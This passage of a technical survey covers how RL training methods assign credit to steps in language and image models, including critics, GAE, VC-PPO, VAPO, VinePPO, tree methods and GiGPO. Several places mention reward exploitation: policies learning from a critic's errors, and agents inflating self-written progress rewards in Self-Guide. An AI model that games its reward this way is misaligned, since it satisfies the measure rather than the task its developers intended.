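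The false push would be harmless in this example because choice 30 has no effect. But if A lowered the chance of success by 0.05, overrating it by 0.1 would still make it look better than B, and training would teach the model to choose the worse option. This is a form of exploitation, even though the objective is still the end reward. It lasts only as long as the critic's error, which the critic has a chance to correct if it keeps training on fresh outputs and their real rewards.

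### DPOK

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins et al., 2023) used a critic in image generation at about the same time as DDPO appeared. It trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 to score higher on ImageReward, a model of human judgements of images and their prompts. The model receives this reward only after it finishes the image.

Fan and colleagues also added a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the original. The KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished pictures can't be computed exactly, so they penalised the divergence at every denoising step, after proving that the sum over steps is at least as large as the divergence for finished pictures. To save computation, their update leaves out the term that accounts for how early steps affect later penalties.

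The critic predicts the final reward from the prompt and the current noisy image. At each step, the method subtracts this prediction from the final reward, which corresponds to λ = 1. This baseline reduces variance and, unlike the KL penalty, does not add another training objective.

On the prompt "A dog on the moon", the critic raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51, and a separate aesthetics predictor's score rose slightly, from 5.57 to 5.60. Training on 183 prompts from the Drawbench collection also reached a higher reward in less time with the critic. However, DPOK's basic update multiplies each step's gradient by the raw reward without subtracting a baseline. The comparison therefore shows that a critic is better than no baseline, but subtracting each prompt's average reward might have brought much of the same benefit.

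Most of Fan and colleagues' experiments examined other parts of the method. They trained a separate model on each of four prompts, which tested colour, counting, location and the combination of two objects. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on 20,000 of its own pictures, weighted by reward. Reinforcement learning used the same number of pictures but generated new ones as the model changed. It reached higher ImageReward scores on all four prompts, and eight human raters preferred its pictures for both quality and match to the prompt. On "A green colored rabbit", removing the KL penalty led to garish colours and unnatural shapes. Given the prompt "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey brand, the original model tended to draw whiskey. Training raised the score from −0.52 to 1.12 and produced flowers.

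When training on many prompts at once, Fan and colleagues used the critic throughout and generated 50,000 pictures. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 captions from the MS-CoCo dataset and from 0.13 to 0.58 on the Drawbench prompts. The aesthetic scores also rose by 0.04 on both sets, so at least by that measure, the higher reward did not lower general picture quality.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with DPOK on the four single prompts, using the same original model, reward and lightweight fine-tuning method, which trains a small set of added weights. DDPO scored higher on every prompt, even though it trained one model for all four. But they took DPOK's scores from the published paper, which reports them at only one point in training, and the learning rates and other settings differed. DDPO also had no KL penalty, so its training was less constrained in raising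 the reward. On the prompt about four wolves, DDPO's aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures, a sign of exploitation.

We can learn little about critics from this comparison. Fan and colleagues describe the critic as an addition for their runs with many prompts, so the single-prompt scores probably come from models trained without one. DDPO used the running average reward for each prompt as a baseline. A later image method, TDPO, also has a temporal critic.

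### Why critics fail on long reasoning

For a language model, the critic is a network that outputs a number after each token instead of choosing the next token. When models wrote short chat replies, engineers commonly initialized the critic from the reward model, which scores finished replies, and set λ to 0.95. Both choices cause problems when the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

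Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, applied PPO in this way to a model with 32 billion parameters that they had prepared to reason at length. As soon as training began, its answers became much shorter, and its accuracy fell. The reward didn't obviously favor short answers, since it came from a rule that checked only the final answer, and Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the critic.

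The first fault was that the critic started as a reward model. A reward model learns to score only complete answers, and it tends to give low scores to text that breaks off early. The critic therefore predicts a rising value as the answer grows, regardless of how good the reasoning is. Each rise is a positive temporal-difference error. GAE adds these errors up, so tokens near the beginning get the most inflated advantages. Yuan and colleagues argue that this led the model to favour early tokens and write less. The last step of this explanation is incomplete, since a bonus that depended only on a token's position would act as a baseline and average out. But when they trained the critic beforehand on outputs from the unchanged model, the answers no longer collapsed, which is good evidence that the critic caused the problem.

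The second fault was that the reward faded with distance from the final token. In GAE, the error at the final token contributes to the advantage of a token l steps earlier with weight λ^l, which is about 0.006 for λ = 0.95 and l = 100. Further back, the advantage consists almost entirely of differences between the critic's predictions. If the critic's training targets use the same λ, then for most of a long answer they depend on its own predictions and hardly at all on the reward.

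### VC-PPO and VAPO

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, VC-PPO, pretrains the critic and uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic trains with λ = 1, so its target at every token is the final reward, while the policy keeps a lower λ to limit noise. They tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO got 5.6% of answers right, GRPO got 35.8% and VC-PPO got 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The advantage did not extend to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 49.4%.

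The AIME score depended heavily on the policy's λ. It was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and only 29.4% at 1. So the critic's predictions within an answer were useful, but relying on them too heavily did harm. Yuan and colleagues claim that the policy gradient stays unbiased with any value function. This holds for the prediction that GAE subtracts as a baseline, but not for the later predictions that it uses in place of the reward when λ is below 1. Those later predictions caused the false push in the 50-choice example.

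A fixed λ also treats short and long answers differently, since the reward fades much more over 10,000 tokens than over 100. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made λ depend on the length of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha \ell}$$

Here ℓ is the number of tokens and α is a constant that VAPO sets to 0.05. An answer of 400 tokens gets the usual 0.95, while one of 10,000 tokens gets 0.998. In the longer answer, a token 1,000 steps from the end now receives the final error with a weight of about 0.14 instead of practically zero. The weight for the first token is only about two billionths, so VAPO still depends heavily on its critic.

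VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 with another 32-billion-parameter model, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61. DAPO, an improved variant of GRPO that uses no critic, had reached 50. The table shows the effect of removing each of VAPO's three changes that concern the critic.

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
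| VAPO with a fixed λ | 45 |
| DAPO, no critic | 50 |
| Complete VAPO | 60 |

Every version of VAPO with a weakened critic did worse than DAPO, which has no critic, so a bad critic was worse than none. The complete method's ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence that a good critic helps, because four of VAPO's seven changes to PPO don't involve the critic, and removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. One of the four, which DAPO lacks, is an extra term that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without it, VAPO scored 54.

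### Errors that remain

Even a critic that predicts the final reward fairly well may give individual steps the wrong weight. A step's weight depends on the difference between neighbouring predictions, which is usually small compared with the predictions. If the true value rises from 0.60 to 0.63 and the critic predicts 0.62 and then 0.59, both predictions are within 0.04 of the true values, but the step gets a negative weight when it should get a positive one.

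*TPPO* (2026) gives evidence that this happens in practice. It compares a PPO critic's predictions with values estimated from sampled completions, and includes examples where the critic predicts a fall but the estimated value rises, or the reverse. The critic got the direction right less often as training went on. An ordinary critic predicts the value at each point separately, and its training doesn't directly target the change between points. The proposed replacement predicts the changes and adds them up to get the value. It adds them in log-odds, so that a probability near 0 or 1 can keep changing without leaving the allowed range.

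*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes the problem to the limited power of a critic that must output a value in a single pass. To judge a half-finished proof, a critic may have to work out whether the argument so far is sound. The paper proposes GenAC, a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value. VinePPO uses no learned critic and instead estimates values by sampling completions.

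It is still unclear whether this approach has other weaknesses. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) asks whether a critic's predictions hold up on problems unlike those in its training data, and whether GAE assigns credit precisely enough when an early error in a very long solution invalidates everything after it.

### Critics for larger models

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained critics for models with 1.5 billion to 397 billion parameters and found two further problems in VC-PPO's pretraining stage.

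One was a lack of suitable examples. When the untrained 35-billion-parameter model wrote more than 24,000 tokens, it was right 5% of the time. A critic pretrained on such outputs has little chance to learn what a long and successful solution looks like. Later in training, 61.8% of the model's answers of that length were correct. Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained the critic on outputs from models of different strengths. This critic made better predictions early in training, and the model learned faster and ended with a higher score. The pretraining sets also differed in size, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

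The other problem was the critic's new output layer. In the 35-billion-parameter model, this layer had 2,048 weights but accounted for more than 99% of the squared length of the gradient in the first ten updates. Training normally scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a set limit, so the new layer's large gradient also shrank the gradient for the rest of the network. Starting the layer with smaller weights reduced the critic's early prediction error from 0.72 to 0.45. Raising the length limit from 1 to 10 cut the share of updates with scaled-down gradients from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final error was about the same.

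Shen and colleagues compared the result with GRPO-X, their strengthened version of GRPO. Both methods sampled several answers per prompt, which already gave GRPO-X a baseline for each problem. The critic therefore helped mainly by assigning different credit to different tokens.

| Model | Benchmarks | GRPO-X | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 5 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 3 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
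| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 7 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2, 397 billion | 5 | 85.1 | 87.3 |

Part of the gain at 35 billion parameters comes from choosing prompts of medium difficulty, which S3AC identifies using the critic's prediction from the prompt alone. Without this selection, the score was 79.0. The largest model was trained without it, so its gain of 2.2 points has a different source. The critic made each update take 27% to 40% longer. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the training runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

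The critic helped more when the model wrote only one answer per prompt. With no other answers to the same prompt for comparison, methods without a critic commonly use the average reward of the whole batch, which ignores how hard each problem is. The critic gave failed answers an average advantage near zero on hard problems and a strongly negative advantage on easy ones. At 35 billion parameters, S3AC reached 80.9, while the better of two methods without a critic peaked at 70.4 and then declined. On R1-Distill, however, one method without a critic scored slightly higher than S3AC, at 30.4 to 29.8.

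S3AC uses VAPO's formula for λ but sets α to 1.5 instead of 0.05. The first token of a long answer then receives the final error with a weight of about 0.51. The critic still distinguishes between tokens, but the real reward has much more influence.

### When a critic is worth having

In the 50-choice example, the faulty critic was better with few samples and worse with many. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, found a similar pattern in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes, where the batch size B is the number of trajectories behind each update. For the direction of the update, they derived the approximation

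$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(\hat{g}_B,\, g)\bigr] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

The left side measures how closely an update points along the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match. The number c is the value of this measure when averaging over unlimited samples, so bias lowers it, and ν is the ratio of squared noise to squared signal for one sample. In the 50-choice example, the average-reward baseline has c = 1 and ν = 49, while the one-step advantage from the faulty critic has c ≈ 0.995 and ν ≈ 0.03.

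Wei and colleagues checked this on simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million trajectories. In HalfCheetah, a running-robot task, the formula's predictions had a typical error of 0.003. GRPO's ν rose from 144 to 4,032 as runs grew from 5 to 200 actions. PPO's updates always had a lower c than GRPO's and usually a lower ν. When PPO relied heavily on the critic, its c also fell further during training, which fits *TPPO*'s finding that critics get worse at predicting the direction of change.

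The language-model runs followed the same pattern. In mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16. With batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO beat the version of PPO that relied most on the critic (α = 0.1) and tied with the two that relied on it less. For agents that ran commands in a terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512. With batches of 2,048 trajectories, all methods were within 0.6 points of one another. The agent results come from a single training run per setting.

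In mathematics, these critics received the reference answer and a solution, and in the terminal tasks they received the grading tests and the target state. An ordinary critic doesn't receive these inputs, and neither did the policy. Such information can make prediction easier without biasing the baseline, as long as it doesn't depend on the action the model is about to take.

On the control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline (λ = 1) worked almost as well as α = 1.5, with scores differing by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the benefit came from subtracting a good prediction, and the finer distinctions between steps that bootstrapping adds contributed little. Yuan and colleagues saw the opposite in long mathematical reasoning, where using λ = 1 for the policy lowered the score by more than 12 points, so the control result may not carry over to language models.

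Wei and colleagues also compared computing time. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the GPU time, 91 GPU-hours against 342. With the largest batch, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less GPU time. Generating the trajectories took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in those tasks, not counting the processors that ran the simulated terminals. Using a critic to reduce the number of trajectories needed saves more when each trajectory takes more computation to generate.

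## Comparing alternative continuations from the same step

A training method can estimate the value of an unfinished output without a critic. It goes back to that point, lets the model finish the output several times and averages the rewards:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

Here K is the number of rollouts from state s, and R_k is the final reward of the k-th rollout. The average of these rewards is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of s. The estimated advantage of a step is the average from the state just after it minus the average from the state just before it. The final step needs no rollouts after it, because the output is complete and its actual reward can be used.

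Rollouts from the current policy give the right value on average. If the reward is 1 or 0, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

With nine rollouts from a point where the model succeeds half the time, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 0.17, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts. The standard error is much smaller when V is near 0 or 1, because almost all the rollouts then end the same way. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so it contains the errors of both. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, and each estimate uses nine rollouts, the estimated advantage is still negative about a quarter of the time.

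These errors are independent from one sample to the next, unlike a critic's. They cancel over many samples, so the model can't learn to favor states with overestimated values. It can still learn to exploit a faulty end reward.

The drawback is the amount of extra text the model has to generate. If an answer has ten steps of equal length and the method runs nine rollouts from the start of each, it generates 90 extra completions. These range from whole answers at the first step to a tenth of an answer at the last, and together they are as long as 49.5 full answers.

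Rollouts can reduce noise less than ordinary samples do for the same amount of generation, as the 50-choice example shows. With a shared score, the squared noise for one sample was 49 times the squared signal. If we divide the run into ten blocks of five choices and use nine rollouts at the start of each block, the ratio falls to about 5.7. Most of the remaining noise comes from the four irrelevant choices in the same block as the decisive one. If we instead used the same amount of generation to produce 50 ordinary samples and averaged their updates, the ratio would fall to about 1. Rollouts would be more efficient here only if training on an answer took at least five and a half times as much compute as generating it. They become more attractive when prompts are scarce or when the method can also train on the completions.

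*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used this technique long before the current reasoning models, training a network to generate poems, speeches and music one token at a time. The reward was the probability, estimated by a second network called the discriminator, that a finished sequence came from real data. The discriminator could not score unfinished sequences, so for each token the method completed the sequence several times with the current generator and averaged the discriminator's scores. Yu and colleagues kept retraining the discriminator as the generator improved, which also changed the reward for finished sequences.

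### VinePPO

VinePPO applies rollouts to mathematical reasoning. It replaces PPO's critic with value estimates from nine rollouts at the start of each reasoning step, and gives every token in a step the same advantage. The rest of PPO stays the same, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the value estimates. Math-Shepherd uses similar rollouts to label training data for a model that grades reasoning steps.

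The VinePPO paper tests the method on two models, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion). Each model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions from GSM8K or from MATH, a set of competition problems. During reinforcement learning, correct final answers received a reward of 1 and all others received 0. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, not counting VinePPO's rollouts. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved in one attempt.

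| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

RhoMath's accuracy on MATH rose with the number of rollouts per step, from 19.9% with one to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Even a single rollout beat the critic, although for a state with a value of 0.5 it is no more informative than a coin flip. The rollouts' random errors seem to have done less harm here than the critic's systematic ones.

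The rollouts made each round of training up to five times slower for RhoMath and up to twice as slow for DeepSeekMath, but VinePPO needed far fewer rounds. On MATH, it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with RhoMath and two thirds of the time with DeepSeekMath. It also saved memory because it doesn't need a critic, which takes 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. These are good results against PPO, whose settings the developers had tuned carefully. They don't show whether GRPO would have caught up if it had used the extra computation to generate more answers, as it did with large batches in the experiments of Wei and colleagues.

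To find out why the critic did worse, the developers estimated the true value at each step of DeepSeekMath's MATH solutions from 256 rollouts and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. The critic's share of correct predictions started low and gradually reached 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time throughout training. An average of nine rollouts can't be that accurate for every true value. If the true value is 0.5, the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away. Most of the states must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, where a few rollouts are enough.

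The VinePPO paper also tested how often each method ranked the best of five possible next steps highest, with all five sampled from the same point. For most of the training, the critic picked the best step hardly more often than chance, while VinePPO usually picked it. The critic still explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the rewards, which is the usual measure of how well a critic is trained. A critic can score well on this measure by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, without identifying which steps help. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the text resembled its training data less. VinePPO's errors shrank there because less of the solution remained to be sampled, so the outcome varied less.

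### Trees of reasoning and denoising steps

VinePPO uses its rollouts only to estimate values. A tree method also trains on its rollouts. The model writes a step in several ways, continues each version in several ways, and so on until every branch has a finished output and a reward. The value of a branching point is the average reward of all the outputs that follow from it.

*TreeRPO* (2025) applies this to mathematical reasoning, comparing alternative versions of a step as GRPO compares whole answers. Training with this method raised the average accuracy of the Qwen-2.5-Math model from 19.0% to 35.5%, but that gain includes whatever ordinary GRPO would have achieved.

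Trees suit image generation well because the number of steps is fixed and the designer can choose which steps are random. *TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) starts a tree from one sample of initial noise. Denoising is deterministic except in a short window of consecutive steps. At each step in the window, every partial image branches into several children with different added noise. With three children at each of three steps, the tree ends in 27 images. The window's position changes at random between rounds of training, but it usually falls early in denoising.

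Branching early saves less computation than branching later. With ten denoising steps, generating 27 pictures separately takes 270 passes through the network. A tree that branches at the first three steps takes 202, and one that branches at the fourth, fifth and sixth takes 124.

TreeGRPO subtracts the whole tree's average score from each finished picture's score and divides by the standard deviation. The results, called advantages, apply to the last branching step. Each earlier step gets an average of its children's advantages. Suppose the first split produces partial pictures A and B. The pictures that grow from A score 9, 8 and 7, and those from B score 4, 3 and 2. The overall average is 5.5, so before dividing by the standard deviation, A gets +2.5 and B gets −2.5, which is reasonable because A led to higher-scoring pictures.

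Credit for the later step is less accurate. The best of B's three pictures gets 4 − 5.5 = −1.5, so training discourages the later choice that produced it. Comparing the picture with B's average of 3 would have given +1. The later choice's score still includes the effect of the earlier one, which adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it.

TreeGRPO's average over children gives more weight to those whose added noise was more probable under the model. This counts the probability twice, because random sampling already produces probable children more often. When the children's rewards are equally noisy, a plain average has lower variance than the weighted one, although Ding and Ye present the weighting as a way to reduce variance.

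The comparison of TreeGRPO with DanceGRPO and MixGRPO used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on the HPS-v2.1 preference score. Like TreeGRPO, MixGRPO adds noise only within a window of steps, but it does not build a tree. Times are in seconds per round of training. The last three scores use measures that were not part of the reward. CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Method | Seconds per round | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetics | CLIP |
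|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.273 | 0.887 | 5.95 | 0.400 |
| DanceGRPO | 173.5 | 0.356 | 1.367 | 6.31 | 0.377 |
| MixGRPO | 145.4 | 0.365 | 1.226 | 6.43 | 0.361 |
| TreeGRPO | 72.0 | 0.374 | 1.329 | 6.51 | 0.370 |

TreeGRPO's reported 2.4-fold speedup over DanceGRPO refers to time per round. Tree size strongly affected both time and score. A tree with eight pictures took 39 seconds but reached an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.327, well below DanceGRPO, while one with 64 pictures took 126 seconds and reached 0.382. All the methods lowered the CLIP score. Changing the credit assignment would probably not fix this, because the reward measured general preference.

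*BranchGRPO* (2025) also starts from shared noise and splits at chosen steps, with a setting that controls how much the branches differ. In their survey of GRPO for image and other generation, Liu and colleagues list a 16% improvement in alignment over DanceGRPO with 55% less training time, and a 4.7× speedup for a hybrid version.

### One random step at a time

*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of a single denoising step. The model denoises deterministically up to that step, adds different random noise there to create several branches, and finishes each branch deterministically. Nothing after the branching point is random, so one completion per branch is enough, and any difference between the branches' final images must come from the noise added at that step. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) relates this method to "vine" sampling in TRPO, an older reinforcement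 learning algorithm, which also used several branches to reduce the variance of its estimates.

The method repeats the procedure at every step. For each prompt, it uses four samples of initial noise and creates six branches from each, giving 24 pictures per step. It compares only pictures with the same initial noise. This removes the problem in the TreeGRPO example, since a branch never gets credit or blame for where it started.

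Randomizing one step at a time also shows which steps affect the reward most. He et al. generated 24 pictures for each of 200 prompts and measured how much the PickScore reward varied when only one step was random. The reward varied most when that step was among the first few and hardly at all when it was among the last few. They therefore gave early steps larger updates, in proportion to the noise added at each step.

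On GenEval, TempFlow-GRPO reached 95% after about 2,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed about 5,600. After 3,800 steps, TempFlow-GRPO scored 97% and Flow-GRPO 88%. Comparing by training steps overstates TempFlow-GRPO's advantage, because each of its steps requires generating more images. With ten denoising steps, generating 24 branches at every step takes about 4.7 times as many network passes as generating 24 images without branching. But on the PickScore task, TempFlow-GRPO also scored higher for the same number of GPU-hours.

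Separate tests suggest that most of the gain on GenEval came from larger updates for early steps rather than branching. After 1,200 training steps, the larger updates raised the score from 82% to 92%. Branching added about 5 points, and comparing pictures that started from the same noise added about 2. The larger updates require no extra pictures once someone has measured which steps usually matter.

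### Agents that use tools

For an agent, going back to an earlier step may mean restoring files, a browser session or a database as well as the text. Zhang distinguishes three kinds of restoration: feeding the earlier text back into the model, restoring the model's exact internal state, and restoring the outside environment. Feeding back the text does not restore a deleted file. Zhang recommends repeating the same branch several times to see how much the results vary without any deliberate change.

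If the full state can be restored, researchers can compare two tool calls by running each from the same starting point and continuing both under the same rules. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of how much better one call is than the other. A simulator or a program in an isolated container may allow the state to be restored. A live website may change between attempts, and an agent can't undo a sent email or a real purchase.

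Even with a perfect reset, nine rollouts from every turn would take about 38 million tokens per run for the 64-turn software-repair runs that Zhang cites. Branching at only a few turns uses fewer tokens. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ARPO, which branches adaptively because the model's uncertainty tends to jump after a tool call.

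GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) compares alternative actions without extra sampling. It uses the several runs that GRPO already samples for each task, which often pass through the same state of the environment. GiGPO groups the actions that the agent took from each repeated state and compares the rewards that followed. This comparison gives each action a step-level advantage, which GiGPO adds to GRPO's advantage for the whole run.

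Suppose five runs of a household task reach the same kitchen with the fridge closed. Three open the fridge, and two of those succeed. The other two go to the sink and fail. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the average reward is 0.4, so before any scaling the three fridge actions get advantages of +0.6, +0.6 and −0.4, and the sink actions get −0.4 each. Opening the fridge has the higher average advantage, even though one run that did so failed. GiGPO also discounts later rewards, so an action that leads to success sooner gets more credit. If a state occurs only once, the action taken there has no alternatives to compare with and gets only the advantage of its run.

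These comparisons assume that the matching states are equivalent. Two agents may reach the same web page when only one has read the instructions on an earlier page. That agent may choose a better link and also be more likely to succeed for other reasons, so the link gets too much credit. A true reset avoids this because both actions start from the same history.

Zhang gives an extreme case in which the record is not enough to tell whether an action helps or harms. A hidden switch is on half the time, and the agent always succeeds by using tool A when it is on and tool B when it is off. The text, actions and rewards would be the same if A worked in both positions and B only when the switch was off, or if B worked in both positions and A only when the switch was on. A is the better tool on average in the first case, and B in the second. More runs of this kind would not distinguish the two cases,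 but trying both tools from a restored state would.

### Judging actions in hindsight

When an agent can't return to a state and doesn't happen to revisit it, the outcome of the run still contains some information about its actions. For a reward of 1 or 0, Bayes's rule gives

$$Q(s,a) = V(s)\,\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the run succeeded. Suppose an agent in some state checks the error log 20% of the time overall, but 60% of the time in runs that later succeed. Checking the log therefore triples the chance of success from that state, for example from an average of 0.3 to 0.9. The formula needs no new rollouts, but the numerator is hard to estimate by counting because too few runs of a long task usually pass through the same state.

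HCAPO instead uses a language model as a critic after the run has ended. Given the outcome, the model reasons about the earlier actions and refines the estimated value of each step. Wang and colleagues cite HCAPO as showing that methods without value estimates, such as GRPO, assign credit to individual steps inaccurately when rewards are rare.

Such a judge can work where a reset is impossible, but like a learned critic, it can assign credit wrongly. It may rate a sensible action as harmful because the run later failed, or credit a plausible action that made no difference. Zhang treats these judgments as proxies for causal credit until someone has checked them against real continuations.

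Wang and colleagues also tested their own method, Self-Guide, in which the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. The assessment helps the agent choose the action and earns a reward of +0.1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative. Self-Guide adds these rewards to the end reward and gives GRPO the total, so all the turns in a run share one advantage even though each turn has its own score.

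The experiments used ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Each cell shows three success rates in percent, first with GRPO alone, then with written assessments added, and then with those assessments also counting as rewards.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 72.7, 81.3, 89.8 | 42.6, 49.3, 52.1 | 32.0, 49.2, 56.3 |
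| Qwen3, 4 billion | 86.7, 91.4, 96.9 | 59.3, 62.6, 65.0 | 71.9, 77.3, 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 83.6, 92.2, 95.3 | 64.0, 72.5, 75.4 | 65.6, 76.6, 80.5 |

Both changes helped in every case, but in eight of the nine comparisons more than half of the gain came from writing the assessments, before they affected the reward. The extra reward is also easy to exploit, because the agent writes the assessments itself and ten positive ones add as much reward as completing the task. Wang and colleagues therefore left this reward out for the first 40 training steps, raised it to full strength over the next 10, and phased it out between steps 70 and 80.

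## Scoring unfinished images with the reward model

At every denoising step, an image generator's output implies an estimate of the finished picture. A reward model can score that estimate, which takes less computation than completing the unfinished picture many times. The change in score from just before a step to just after it is the step's gain. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and DenseGRPO train each denoising step on its own gain, whereas Flow-GRPO gives every step the same credit.

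### Predicting the clean image

Reward models such as PickScore learn from finished pictures, so their scores mean little when the input is mostly noise. The obvious remedy is to remove the noise first. As in Flow-GRPO's formula, the noisy image x_t contains a share t of noise, and the network's output v is the predicted noise minus the picture. Subtracting t times v therefore leaves an estimate of the clean picture:

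$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v$$

This is the one-step Tweedie estimate. It needs no extra pass through the network, because the sampler computes v anyway.

Many different pictures could have produced the same noisy image, and the network learns to predict their average. Early in denoising, this average is a blur. Fine detail appears last, because natural pictures have most of their power in coarse patterns, while the noise has equal power at every scale. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio for each spatial frequency k:

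$$\text{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

The positive constant α describes how quickly an image's power falls off towards finer patterns. When t is near 1, only the broad layout is visible through the noise, and edges and textures emerge as t approaches 0.

*Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models misrank these blurry, partly denoised estimates, favouring simple, cartoonish images with strong edges over softer ones that would become more detailed. Fine-tuning the reward model to predict the score of the finished picture from a blurry estimate in the same run can reduce this bias.

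The problem is milder for models built to generate images in very few steps. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) reports that for one such model, SD-Turbo, predicted clean images and actual outputs get similar average scores. Individual images could still be ranked incorrectly, though.

Denoising the picture the rest of the way in several deterministic steps gives a sharper estimate. This produces one possible picture rather than an average of many, but it takes extra passes through the network. Unlike in TempFlow-GRPO, the later sampling steps usually add noise too, so they could also lead to other pictures.

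### A gain is a one-step advantage

Let r_k be the score of the estimated clean image after k denoising steps, so that r_0 belongs to the starting noise and r_T to the finished picture. The gain of step k is g_k = r_k − r_{k−1}. The intermediate scores cancel when we add up the gains:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} g_k = r_T - r_0$$

If all pictures in a group start from the same noise, they have the same r_0, so the picture with the largest total gain also has the highest final reward. Even then, training on gains in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and DenseGRPO is not equivalent to training on the final reward, because both credit each step only with its immediate gain. The two kinds of training would be equivalent if each step also received credit for all later gains.

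The immediate gain is the one-step advantage (generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0), with the reward model as the critic. The update is unbiased only if the score after the step equals the expected final reward, apart from any error that doesn't depend on what the step did. The score before the step is only a baseline, so the average update still pushes each step towards images that the reward model scores highly immediately afterwards.

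Suppose a half-denoised portrait is equally likely to become a face turned left or a face turned right. Either finished picture would score 1, so the true value of the noisy image is 1. The one-step estimate of the finished picture averages the two faces into a blur, which scores 0.2. The next step determines which way the face turns, and the score rises to 1. That step gets 0.8 in credit, although its true advantage is zero.

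This error adds noise but no bias, because the step gets 0.8 whichever way the face turns. The harm occurs one step earlier. That step might lead either to the ambiguous image or to one that is certain to become a mediocre picture with a score of 0.6. The scores right after the step are 0.2 and 0.6, so training favours the mediocre picture, even though the ambiguous image is worth 0.4 more. Crediting the earlier step with both gains would rank the two options correctly, since 0.2 + 0.8 is more than 0.6, but it would also bring back some of the noise that dense signals are meant to remove.

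In *Diamond Maps*, Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) call scoring the average image "highly biased". The error, known as the Jensen gap, arises because the score of an average is generally not the average of the scores. A full deterministic completion would avoid it here by producing one of the two faces, which would score 1.

We can partly check a critic by averaging the gains at each step. Exact advantages average to zero over the steps a policy might take from a given state. So if nearly all the gains at some step have the same sign, the scores before and after that step can't both be right on average.

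### Stepwise-Flow-GRPO

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO estimates the clean image with five deterministic substeps from each noisy image and scores the result once. All N pictures in a group share their starting noise. The advantage of step k in picture i is

$$A_k^i = \frac{g_k^i - \operatorname{mean}(g)}{\operatorname{std}(g)}$$

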